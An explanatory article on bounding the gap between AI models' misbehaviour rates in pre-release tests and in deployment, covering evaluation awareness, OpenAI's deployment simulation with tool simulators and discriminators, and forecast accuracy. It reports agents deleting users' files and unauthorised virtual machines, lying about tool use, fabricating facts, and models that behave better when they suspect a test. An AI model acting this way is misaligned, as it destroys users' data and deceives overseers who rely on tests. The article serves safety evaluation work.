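# Bounding how differently an AI model behaves in tests and in real use

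## What the gap is and how to state it as a number

AI companies test a model before release to estimate how often it will lie to users, help with a crime, destroy data or otherwise misbehave in deployment, when people use it for real work. The model may behave differently in deployment than it did in those tests. The *test-versus-deployment gap* is the rate of a given misbehaviour in real use minus its rate in tests. It can also be stated as a ratio, the real-use rate divided by the test rate. A gap above zero, or a ratio above one, means that the model misbehaves more often in real use than in tests. The sign is a convention, and *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite one. It subtracts the real-use rate from the test rate, so a model that misbehaves more in real use gets a negative number.

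### A coding agent that deletes files

A coding agent is a language model that completes programming tasks by running commands on a computer. In July 2026 OpenAI looked into reports that its model GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the team behind OpenAI's coding agent Codex, said the deletions mostly happened when the user had given the agent full access to the machine, with no sandbox (a sealed-off area that keeps commands away from everything outside it) and no automatic review (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the model tried to point the HOME variable, which holds the location of the user's personal folder, at a temporary directory, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake. According to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*, developers had also seen the model delete entire production databases.

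Deletion was a known risk, and OpenAI had trained an earlier coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, to avoid data-destructive actions, according to that model's system card (the safety document that accompanies a release). In the card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes a case from its own internal use in which a user authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. When the agent could not find them, it picked three others without asking, killed the processes running there and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work may have been lost. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 took actions of this severity more often than its predecessor, and calls the absolute rates low but gives no figure in the text. Anthropic keeps an internal log of similar incidents with its own agents, including one in which an agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading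 an instruction.

Suppose a developer gives such an agent 1,000 test tasks, each with an opportunity to delete something it should leave alone, and it never does. An agent that makes this mistake once in 1,000 tasks on average would still have a 37% chance of making no such deletions in the test. With 95% confidence, the result excludes only rates above about 300 per 100,000, and only under the test conditions. If every run took place in a sandbox with a disposable home folder, the agent could have made the mistake Sottiaux described without anyone losing anything or perhaps noticing. Running 100,000 tasks in that sandbox would largely remove the uncertainty due to chance, but the test conditions would be the same.

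### Where the gap comes from

Some of the gap comes from context: what people ask the model to do and in what situation. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains that test designers cannot foresee every use and tend to pick prompts with particular failures in mind. Tests can therefore show more or less misbehaviour than ordinary use. A suite of deliberately hard prompts will often show more. Small differences in phrasing can also matter. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which a model's tendency to flatter the user differed by 24 percentage points on the grader's scale between prompts phrased as questions and prompts phrased otherwise.

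Another source of the gap is the technical environment, which includes the tools, the permissions, the operator's standing instructions to the model, and the software that generates its replies. The deleted home folders are an example, because a slip caused a loss when the sandbox was missing. According to the GPT-5.6 card, the model can also overreach more when its standing instructions emphasise persistence, so a test without that emphasis would miss some of the overreach. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast the misbehaviour of several OpenAI models and traced most of their largest errors to mismatched environments rather than to changes in what users asked.

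The source of the gap that has drawn the most attention is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. Joe Needham, Giles Edkins and colleagues published an early study of it in May 2025, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. Williams and colleagues later drew on their study for a measure in which a model reads a complete transcript and judges whether it came from real use or an evaluation.

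Researchers can also measure awareness by counting how often a model says, without being asked, that it might be in a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did this with models from 2025 in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. The models played research assistants inside an AI company and had chances to sabotage safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases when it answered directly and in 36.3% when it reasoned first. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. Such counts can only understate awareness because, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes, a model that never mentions a test may still have recognised one.

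A model's suspicion that it is being tested produces a gap only if it changes what the model does and arises at a different rate in tests than in real use. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being in a test increased its covert misbehaviour, and introducing such reasoning reduced it. Souly and colleagues point out that some tasks look suspicious in themselves, so a model may suspect a test whenever it meets one. If real users bring the same tasks in the same proportions, the suspicion also arises in deployment, and the test still represents deployment. But nobody yet uses these models for many of the high-stakes tasks that safety researchers care about.

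Differences in context and environment can cause a gap even if the model can't recognise a test. Such a model would have deleted the same home folders. So a developer who makes a test indistinguishable from real use, as far as the model can tell, prevents the model from recognising the test but may still have a large gap because the test's mix of tasks doesn't match that of real use.

In an example with invented numbers, an agent being tested deletes something without permission in 100 of every 100,000 clean-up tasks and in 1 of every 100,000 other tasks. Clean-up tasks make up 2% of the tests and 10% of what customers ask for. This difference in mix alone raises the rate from about 3 per 100,000 in tests to about 11 in real use. If customers' machines lack the sandbox, and this doubles the rate for every kind of task, the real rate becomes about 22. If the model also recognised some of the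 tests and so refrained from a third of the deletions it would otherwise have made during testing, the real rate is 1.5 times higher still, or about 33. Each of these three factors is less than four, but together they make the real rate about eleven times the test rate.

### Writing the claim down

A claim about how often an agent does something can be checked only if it specifies the behaviour, the unit of counting, the population of users, the period and the confidence level. Nobody can check the claim that an agent rarely deletes files, for example, because it specifies only the behaviour.

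The behaviour needs a definition that a *grader*, the model or person who labels each response, can apply in the same way to tests and to real use. OpenAI, for example, defines the severity level that covers unapproved deletion of cloud data as misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to. Vishwarupe and colleagues require that the same response get the same label in both settings, because otherwise a change in the grader can look like a change in the model. Graders also make mistakes. In the sabotage tests by Souly and colleagues, people reviewed a subset of the runs that an automated grader had flagged and found that every flag in that subset was false.

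The unit can be a turn (one response by the model), a conversation or a whole task run, and the choice greatly changes the number. If an agent misbehaves in 20 of every 100,000 turns, and each turn is independent, it will misbehave at least once in about 4% of task runs that last 200 turns. If the incidents cluster, a smaller share of runs is affected. Even "one test run" can be ambiguous. The software that Souly and colleagues used can rewind a conversation and try again, so they report results separately for the last attempt, for any attempt, and for the average over attempts.

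Published figures mislead most easily about the population they cover. Williams and colleagues counted turns in ChatGPT and left out business accounts, employees, conversations with attached files and all Codex traffic, so their rates don't directly apply to the agent that deleted home folders. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports rates only for sessions that a safety system had already flagged for review. Among these, 6.3% of sessions in which users approved commands by hand contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, against 2.4% of sessions with automated checks. Reading 6.3% as the rate across all sessions would be a serious error.

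As for the period, Williams and colleagues fixed theirs in advance, from day 7 to day 21 after release. They had reason to be specific, since misbehaviour rates often moved more within the life of one model than from one model to the next, though the company's adjustments along the way blur that comparison. With a confidence level added, the claim about the coding agent might read: *with 95% confidence, between days 7 and 21 after release, the agent deletes data without approval in at most 20 more task runs per 100,000 among paying customers than in the pre-release tests.*

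### Absolute gap and ratio

For rare behaviour, the absolute gap can look negligible even when the ratio is large. If a model misbehaves in 1 of every 100,000 turns in tests and in 20 of every 100,000 in real use, the absolute gap is only 19 per 100,000, or 0.019 percentage points, but the ratio is 20. For common behaviour, the ratio can look small even when the absolute gap is large. A rise from 30% in tests to 32% in real use is a ratio of only 1.07, but it adds 2,000 incidents per 100,000 turns.

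The same thing happens with real figures. The last three rows below compare the rates that Williams and colleagues forecast for GPT-5.4 with the rates they later measured in ChatGPT. In "calculator hacking", as they call it, the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

| Behaviour | Test or forecast rate per 100,000 | Real-use rate per 100,000 | Absolute gap per 100,000 | Ratio |
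|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare behaviour (invented) | 1 | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| Common behaviour (invented) | 30,000 | 32,000 | 2,000 | 1.07 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 33.5 | 21 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 195.1 | 2.5 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 339.0 | 246.8 | −92.2 | 0.73 |

Calculator hacking had the worst forecast by ratio, but fabricated facts accounted for almost six times as many unforeseen incidents. A careful claim gives both the absolute gap and the ratio, because they serve different purposes. The number of people affected depends on the absolute gap and the volume of use, so 19 per 100,000 becomes 19,000 extra incidents over 100 million turns. The ratio measures how far off the test's forecast was. For severe behaviour it is often the more useful warning, because an organisation that planned for one incident a month is unprepared for twenty. Williams and colleagues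 say that they care less about absolute error than about large multiplicative errors, for roughly this reason.

The ratio has two weaknesses. The first is that it can hide the direction of the error. Williams and colleagues mostly report a symmetric factor, the larger rate divided by the smaller, so a forecast of double the actual rate and a forecast of half the actual rate both score 2. That suits a study of forecasting accuracy, but anyone making a safety claim has to state whether the forecast is too high or too low.

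The other case is a test with no incidents, where the ratio is undefined because the test rate is zero. The usual fix is to add a small amount to the counts. Williams and colleagues use Jeffreys smoothing, which adds one half to the number of incidents and one to the number of trials. After 1,000 test runs with no incidents, the smoothed test rate is about 50 per 100,000. If the true rate in real use is 20 per 100,000, the ratio is 0.4, which would suggest that the model behaves better in real use than in tests. After 100,000 such runs, the smoothed rate is about 0.5 per 100,000 and the ratio is about 40. The model's behaviour is the same in both cases, so when tests produce no incidents, the ratio mostly reflects how many tests were run.

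### Estimate, interval and bound

Suppose that 10,000 test runs produce two deletions. The *point estimate* of the rate, the single figure that best fits the sample, is 20 per 100,000. A *confidence interval* shows how far off that estimate might be. At the 95% level it runs from about 2.4 to 72 per 100,000, and the method that produces it captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated samples. An *upper bound* limits the rate only from above, which is the side that matters for safety. With 95% confidence, the rate is at most about 63 per 100,000. This is slightly below the top of the interval because the whole 5% allowance for error is on one side. Error bars on a chart do not always show a 95% interval, so it helps to check what they represent. Williams and colleagues' error bars show one standard error, which for two deletions would span only 6 to 34 per 100,000.

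The uncertainty in both rates carries over to the gap between them. Suppose 10,000 runs in real use produce four deletions, against the two in tests. The estimated ratio is 2. If the true rates were equal, at least four of the six deletions would still occur in real use about a third of the time, so the data don't show that a gap exists. They don't show that the gap is small either, because at 95% confidence the ratio could be as high as about 15. These results can be reported as "We found no significant difference" or as "the real rate is at most fifteen times the test rate", but only the second statement limits how large the gap could be.

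### Why a bound on the gap is the stronger claim

A low test score describes how the model behaved in the test. Using it to predict how the model will behave with customers requires assuming that it behaves much the same way in both settings. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) points out that when this assumption fails, the same clean test record is consistent with several models that behave very differently outside the test.

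Vishwarupe and colleagues give a short proof that an average over two settings cannot show how differently a model behaves in each. A model that always misbehaves in one setting and never in the other averages one half over an equal mix of the two, and so does a model that misbehaves half the time in both. More averaging cannot distinguish these models, so the settings have to be measured separately. In the paper's worked example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, which is within a safety limit of 10%. If tests suppress the behaviour by 20 percentage points, the rate in deployment is 25%, far over the limit.

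A bound on the gap rules such cases out. If the test rate is at most 30 per 100,000 and the gap is at most 20, the rate in deployment is at most 50. (If each of the two bounds holds with 95% confidence, their sum is guaranteed only 90%, so a developer who wants 95% overall should establish each at 97.5%.) A higher test rate of 40 with a gap of at most 10 supports the same conclusion, but even a test rate of zero puts no limit on the rate in deployment if the gap is unknown.

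Making a test more tempting does not settle the sign of the gap for behaviour that a model can suppress. If a test gives the model more incentive to misbehave than deployment ever will, one might expect it to behave at least as well in deployment, which would make the gap at most zero. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept claims of this form where evidence confirms the direction. But the most tempting tests can also be the easiest to recognise, and a model that hides a behaviour would hide it there. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage in their scenarios, but concede that a model might attempt it only where it predicted with high confidence that nobody would catch it.

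Measuring the gap requires a rate from real use, but the new model has no users before release. The developer does have users' conversations with the previous model.

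## Replaying real conversations with a new model

The developer cuts each real conversation off just after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next response. The conversation up to and including that message is called a *prefix*, and having a new model continue it is called *resampling*. If the prefixes fairly represent what users will bring to the new model, the developer can use the share of its responses that contain a misbehaviour to forecast the rate in real use. OpenAI calls this procedure *deployment simulation*, and Williams and colleagues described it in June 2026.

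Its forerunner was a set of "production evaluations", which three of the same researchers, Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll, described on OpenAI's alignment research blog in December 2025. The later study uses slightly refined versions of their categories of misaligned behaviour. In the same month, OpenAI also published a deception rate from an A/B test, in which some users get the new model while others keep the old one. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.2 was deceptive in 1.6% of such traffic before its release. An A/B test needs no simulation, but whatever the new model does affects real users. A replay can be run earlier because no user sees the responses.

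### From prefixes to a forecast

The developer begins by sampling eligible user messages uniformly from recent traffic in the product it wants to forecast, such as ChatGPT. A conversation with forty such messages is therefore forty times as likely to supply a prefix as a conversation with one. This weighting is suitable for estimating a rate per turn, but it doesn't give the share of conversations in which something goes wrong. The number of prefixes limits how rare a behaviour the replay can measure. OpenAI puts the limit in its own experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages.

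The *candidate*, the model the developer is considering for release, then writes the next response to each prefix. It should have the same standing instructions, tools and software that it will have in the product. Williams and colleagues generated their ChatGPT responses with a different software pipeline from the one that serves users. They suspect this difference caused most of the error from mismatched environments, and have since corrected it.

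The developer then runs an automated audit of the new responses to find kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and adds anything important to the list of behaviours it will count. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) sorted flagged coding runs by the user's situation and by what the model did wrong. After human review, these groups covered 86.4% of the flags. Some groups had grown since the previous model, including those where GPT-5.5 treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on what it could change in the code, or acted when the user had only asked a question.

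An audit can miss a new kind of misbehaviour if the auditor has no description of it. OpenAI tested this by removing a known category from the instructions of its monitor, which rates severity from 0 to 4, and checking how it then rated examples from that category. Among examples that had previously scored 3, 95% still scored at least 2, but fewer than half still scored 3. At the time, people mainly reviewed transcripts rated 3 or 4, so they might not have seen most instances of a new and serious misbehaviour. If it was common, they would probably still have noticed it from the instances they did see.

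The developer then chooses a grader for each behaviour and keeps it unchanged. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5, with fixed instructions for each of 20 categories, to label only the last response in each conversation. For a candidate model X and a previous model Y, they write r(X → Y) for the misbehaviour rate when X continues prefixes from Y, and r(X) for the rate when people use X after release. The replay uses r(X → Y) to forecast r(X), so its gap between testing and deployment is r(X) − r(X → Y).

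A frozen grader can still be inaccurate. OpenAI ran its coding monitor ten times on each of 21 real transcripts that its researchers had labelled severity 3, and its ratings matched theirs 97.6% of the time. On 63 borderline cases, it flagged severity 3 or above only 69% of the time. If a grader catches 69% of cases both before and after release and raises no false alarms, the ratio of the two rates will be right, but the absolute gap will look too small. A true gap of 20 per 100,000 would appear as about 14.

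The developer should put the predicted rates on record before anyone sees the outcome. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. People were already using the model by then, but the researchers say nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

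After release, the developer applies the same audit and graders to real conversations with the new model. It checks whether the earlier audit missed anything important, whether each known behaviour became more or less common as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were to the real ones. The comparison is fair only if the method has stayed the same. In the card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI explains that it had changed its simulation pipeline too much to check its GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly. The changes may have improved later forecasts, but they left OpenAI without a measurement of the gap for GPT-5.5.

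Some of the simulation's error cancels if the developer replays the same prefixes with both the old and new models and forecasts only the change between them. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT and predicted that concealed uncertainty would fall by 10% and false claims to have completed work by about 30%. It used a fairly loose significance threshold of 0.1 and did not correct for testing many categories.

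Suppose the simulation halves every rate. If the old model misbehaves in 20 of every 100,000 real turns and the new one in 40, the replay shows 10 and 20. The error cancels in the ratio, which is still 2. The developer already knows the old model's real rate, so it can multiply 20 by 2 and forecast 40 for the new model. This correction fails if the simulation distorts the two models' rates by different factors.

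### Whose conversations, and from when

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the "Thinking" models of the GPT-5 series, which reason before they answer. All came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded business, employee and Codex traffic, Temporary Chats, and everything that came through the API, which other companies use to build the model into their own software. They also excluded conversations with attachments, which their processing software couldn't handle.

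The forecast covers only the conversations left after filtering, and so does the check after release, because it uses the same filters. Forecast and outcome could agree perfectly for ordinary chats while the model misbehaves far more often in software built on the API. In an invented example, the replay and the later check both give a rate of 20 incidents per 100,000 turns, but the filters removed 30% of all turns, and the rate in those is 100 per 100,000. The rate across the whole product is then 44 per 100,000, more than double the forecast, and the check would not detect the difference.

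Privacy filters can also change how a model responds or how a grader labels the response. OpenAI strips identifying information from the conversations before using them. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reports an apparent rise in fabricated facts but suspects that this stripping produced false positives, possibly more for one model than for the other. If the false positives do differ between the models, comparing both on the same prefixes would not remove the error.

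A replay may also leave out the product's safeguards around the model. OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns with GPT-5.5 would potentially violate its harassment policy, but expected the real rate to be lower because other layers of protection would act on some of those responses. If a developer compares such a forecast with what users receive, the safeguards will make the model look better behaved than it is. To measure how the model's own behavior differs between the replay and real use, the developer has to count its responses before the safeguards act on them.

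The developer also has to decide how far back to look for prefixes. A long window covers more kinds of use and is less sensitive to the season. A short, recent window may be closer to what people will ask after release. The windows that Williams and colleagues used varied in length:

| Model in use | Sampling window | Days | Approximate number of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | 97 | 200,000 |
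| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | 28 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | 52 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | 15 | 700,000 |

The forecast for GPT-5.4 used prefixes from the GPT-5.2 window. Even the newest was 40 days older than the first conversation in the period they were supposed to represent. The window also included Christmas and the New Year, when people may use ChatGPT less for school and office work.

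Williams and colleagues chose broad time windows, but later concluded that the most recent traffic might have worked better, because rates shifted so much while a single model was in use. In the categories with the largest changes, however, rates differed more between successive models than within one model's time in use, and choosing more recent prefixes would do less to reduce that difference. Recent traffic also can't include uses that begin only when the new model or a new tool arrives.

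### One response or several

Williams and colleagues replay one response per prefix. In a chat, a response is a single message. For a coding agent, it may include many commands and their results, so replaying one response can capture a long piece of work. A one-response replay can't capture how the candidate's earlier responses affect its later ones, because the old model wrote the earlier responses in the prefix and the user was reacting to those.

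Replaying only one response per conversation prefix can underestimate a new model's misbehaviour if one instance makes another more likely. Suppose the new model starts to conceal a mistake in 20 of every 100,000 turns, and after each concealment there is a 50% chance that it conceals something in the next turn too. Over long conversations, its rate will be about 40 per 100,000. If the old model never concealed mistakes, a one-response replay would find only 20 per 100,000, because no prefix would contain an earlier concealment.

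To replay several turns, the developer needs something, usually another model, to write the user's side of the conversation, and that model's mistakes add further error. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, though OpenAI still lists this as a possible way to make the simulation more faithful. The preliminary finding gives some reassurance about ordinary chats, but less about agents that spend hours building on their own earlier work.

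In its internal coding tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, OpenAI partly avoided the problem by drawing some prefixes from employees' work with a nearly finished version of each candidate. The earlier responses in those prefixes are therefore much like the ones the candidate would have written. A developer can do this only if people are already using the candidate internally.

### Tools that depend on outside state

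Many chat responses depend only on the prefix, but an agent's next step often also depends on files, websites and services that may have changed since the original conversation. In the example of the deleted virtual machines, a candidate replaying the task would have to search for the machines by name. They might no longer exist, and the developer might have no record of what else was running during the original task.

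The developer can't safely connect the candidate to live systems, because the candidate might delete real machines. Williams and colleagues point out that the harms they want to forecast, such as leaks of sensitive information or damaging changes, could happen during the test. Even a harmless run could change a file or service that a later run depends on.

They therefore have another language model, the *tool simulator*, write the response that each tool would have given. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues published work on this approach in 2024. When the candidate asks for the contents of a file, for example, the simulator supplies them. A simulator given only the conversation has to guess, and a wrong guess can make the candidate behave differently than it would have in real use. Williams and colleagues gave their simulator four aids to reduce the guesswork.

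One was the original trajectory, the full record of what the old model did after the same prefix and what its tools returned. If the candidate issues the same command, the simulator can return the recorded result, and if the command is similar, it can adapt that result. It can also reproduce temporary faults from the record, such as a brief service outage. According to Williams and colleagues, unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave, so a simulator whose tools always worked would leave out some of the situations in which misbehaviour is most likely. The original trajectory helps less when the candidate takes a very different approach from the old model.

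The simulator also had a copy of the codebase from the time, in an isolated environment called a container. The copy included the matching *commit*, a saved version of the code, and any files that the user had not yet added to the version history. If a command needs nothing outside the codebase, such as the network, the simulator can run it in the container and return the actual result. For example, it can run a test suite on the candidate's code instead of predicting whether the tests would pass.

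For other commands, the simulator could search a database of tool calls and responses from other conversations. Suppose the candidate queries an internal service that the old model never used in that task. The database can show what the service's responses usually look like, including their format and typical error messages, but it can't supply the answer to that particular query.

The simulator also had read-only access to network services and *connectors*, which link the agent to other applications. It could look up what a network request would probably have returned, though the information might be newer than the original conversation. If the candidate tried to send a message or delete a record, the simulator had to invent the result because it couldn't carry out the action. The request still appeared in the transcript, so a grader could count it as misbehaviour even though nothing was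 sent or deleted.

### The experiment on Codex tasks

Williams and colleagues tested the simulator on about 120,000 Codex trajectories from OpenAI employees, sampled uniformly from those for which they had the full state of the code. GPT-5.4 produced the original runs, GPT-5.5 was the candidate, and another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. They then used GPT-5.4 as a *discriminator*, a model that tries to tell test transcripts from real ones. They gave it the shared prefix followed by the real and simulated continuations in random order, and it had to pick the real one. The simulated run's "win rate" is how often the discriminator picked it by mistake, which would be 50% if the discriminator were only guessing.

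The four aids together raised the simulated run's win rate from 11.6% to 49.5%, which means the discriminator ended up choosing correctly about half the time. Each aid tested separately also appeared to help, and the benefits appeared to add up. The discriminator compared GPT-5.5's work with GPT-5.4's, so some of its early success may have come from differences between the two models rather than flaws in the simulated tools.

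The researchers also used AI agents to tune the prompts of the simulator and the discriminator together. Over eight rounds, the agents alternately made the simulated runs more convincing and the discriminator better at detecting them. This made the test harder than one with a fixed discriminator, but the agents tuned the simulator against only one discriminator. A different one might detect other flaws, so a win rate near 50% doesn't by itself prove that the runs are indistinguishable.

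A more direct check on the gap is to replay GPT-5.4's own prefixes with GPT-5.4 and compare its misbehaviour rates with those in the original traffic. Because the model and the prefixes are the same, any difference beyond chance comes from the simulation. OpenAI reports that the rates were "just about" within error bars. For rare behaviours, error bars can be so wide that the simulated and real rates could still differ by a large factor.

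OpenAI's other tests of its simulators gave somewhat lower win rates. For GPT-5.5, an earlier simulator with only the codebase and the original trajectory reached 47.5%. For GPT-5.6, a simulator with all four aids reached 42%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 42.6%. The discriminator was GPT-5.4 in the first test and GPT-5.6 in the other two, so the lower figures might reflect a better discriminator rather than a worse simulator.

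The GPT-6 Astra test covered 54,218 internal Codex tasks. OpenAI included only tasks that used at least one tool and whose conversation and workspace it could recover. This may have left out many of the tasks that depended most on outside systems. The monitor flagged misbehaviour of severity 3 or above in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs (0.063%), against 73 (0.135%) for GPT-5.6 on the same tasks. OpenAI treats these results as evidence about use by its own staff and not as a direct measure of safety for customers, whose tasks are different. Customers may also set up their machines differently, as the deleted home folders showed.

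GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 and 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models had produced the original traffic, so OpenAI considers the win rate more informative about whether the simulation looked like a test. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model's reasoning showed these signs, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than GPT-5.6.

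That comparison suggests that voiced awareness doesn't explain GPT-6 Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6, but it doesn't establish how much GPT-6 Astra would misbehave in real use. Suppose that all 34 of its flagged runs were among the 90.4% that showed no awareness, and that the other 9.6% would have misbehaved at the same rate without that awareness. The overall rate would then be about 11% higher. The increase could be much larger if the model was most suspicious on the tasks that gave it the best opportunities to misbehave, or if it often recognised the simulation without mentioning it.

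## How close the forecasts came to rates after release

OpenAI has checked deployment simulation most thoroughly on ChatGPT, where it can compare each forecast with what the model did after release. Williams and colleagues made this comparison using about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models. GPT-5 was the first in the series, so the researchers took prefixes and starting rates from it but made no forecast for it. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven categories cover content that OpenAI disallows, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine cover misleading the user, such as by inventing the output of a tool.

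The researchers made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts after people had used those models. Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts concerned outcomes nobody on the team had seen.

### What the researchers knew at each stage

Williams and colleagues call their final GPT-5.4 forecasts *outcome-blinded* because they froze the forecasts before anyone on the team looked at the real misbehaviour rates. This stops researchers from adjusting a forecast towards a known answer. But the forecasts were frozen after GPT-5.4 was released, so OpenAI couldn't have used them to decide whether to release it.

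The researchers preregistered the study, recording their forecasts and scoring rules publicly with a date. They planned to compare the simulation with two simpler methods. One assumed that every rate would match GPT-5.2's. The other used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Models fail far more often on these prompts than in ordinary use, so the researchers estimated the ordinary rate from the challenging-prompt rate by fitting a line, on logarithmic scales, to the results of three earlier models. They did this separately for each of the nine categories that had such prompts. Each line was therefore fitted to only three points, and the earlier models had no failures at all for extremism.

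To score a forecast *p* against an observed rate *q*, the researchers calculated a loss:

loss = −[*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)]

The loss is smallest when *p* equals *q*, and it rises steeply when the forecast is far too low. For each category, the researchers subtracted the simpler method's loss from the simulation's, then averaged the differences. If the two methods were equally good, each difference could as easily have had the opposite sign. Nine categories allow 512 combinations of signs. In the final analysis, 24 of these gave an average at least as favourable to the simulation as the actual result, so the *p*-value is 24/512, or 0.047.

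The results changed as the researchers revised the forecasts and corrected errors:

| Stage | *p*-value against GPT-5.2's rates | *p*-value against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections, outcomes seen | 0.66 | 0.047 |

One correction fixed an error in calculating the challenging-prompt estimates, which made them more accurate. The other changed GPT-5.2's recorded rate of fabricated facts from 74 to 267.7 per 100,000 turns. The simulation forecast a rate of 127.2 for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 322.3. The wrong GPT-5.2 figure had made the simulation appear more accurate in this category than assuming no change from GPT-5.2, but that assumption was much closer.

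The researchers made these corrections after seeing the outcomes, so they say the 0.047 result should not count as confirmatory. The March forecasts are the only ones that existed before release, and they didn't clearly beat either of the simpler methods. The April comparison with challenging prompts suggests that the more realistic simulation was better, but that comparison used the faulty version of the challenging-prompt estimates.

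### Directions and rates

The simulation did better at the simpler task of predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. The nine categories with challenging prompts give 27 changes to predict over the three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these 13, and challenging prompts did so in 7. The simulation's one error was to predict that sexual content would become less common in GPT-5.2, when the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

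Three of the six mistakes that challenging prompts made on large changes were in the extremism category. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the prompts predicted no change, and the researchers counted each tie as wrong. This is a weakness in the prompts, but it comes from one category. Without extremism, the simulation got 9 of 10 large changes right and challenging prompts got 7. Of the 14 smaller changes, challenging prompts got 9 right and the simulation got 8. When Williams and colleagues included the categories without challenging prompts, the simulation's accuracy on large changes was 84%.

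A forecast can predict the direction of a change correctly and still be far off on the rate. The simulation correctly predicted that extremist content would become more common in GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 4.6 per 100,000, about 3.5 times the forecast of 1.3.

Across all 60 forecasts, three releases with 20 categories each, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1 to 10 counts as much as one from 10 to 100. This is weak evidence of accuracy because some categories are about a hundred times as common as others, so any method that identifies the common ones will score well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 when GPT-5.2's old rates are used as the forecast. Correlation also ignores an error that is the same proportion in every category, so it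 would be 1 even if every forecast were a tenth of the real rate.

OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 times, so a typical forecast for a behaviour with a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. It adds that the largest errors can be roughly ten times as big. The table compares some GPT-5.4 forecasts with GPT-5.2's rates and the outcomes, all per 100,000 turns. "Confirmation hacking" means asking needless questions instead of doing the task, and "emotional reliance" means encouraging an unhealthy dependence on the model.

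| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Real rate ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 0.78 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
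| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The best result is for lying about tools. The simulation correctly predicted that this would become about three times as common, an increase no one could have inferred from GPT-5.2's rate.

The large errors, however, were all underestimates. For nine of the 20 forecasts, the model misbehaved more than 1.5 times as often after release as the simulation had predicted. The forecasts that were too high were all off by less than a factor of 1.5. A developer therefore could not have relied on the GPT-5.4 forecasts as upper limits.

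### Why the old rates were hard to beat

The simulation's forecasts had a lower loss than forecasts that reused GPT-5.2's rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. Williams and colleagues give two reasons. In many categories, GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2, so assuming no change was a good forecast. The simulation also has a persistent bias, which hurts its forecasts most where the rates changed little.

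The scoring rule also gives more weight to errors in common behaviours. The simulation's disadvantage in forecasting fabricated facts almost exactly cancelled its large advantage in forecasting lies about tools, and calculator hacking added another large loss. Even without calculator hacking, the simulation would have scored slightly worse than the old rates.

The simulation was closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by at least 1.5 times, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Large changes matter more to a release decision, but this comparison is partly circular, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least 1.5 times when the rate changes by that much. The developer also doesn't know before release which categories will change.

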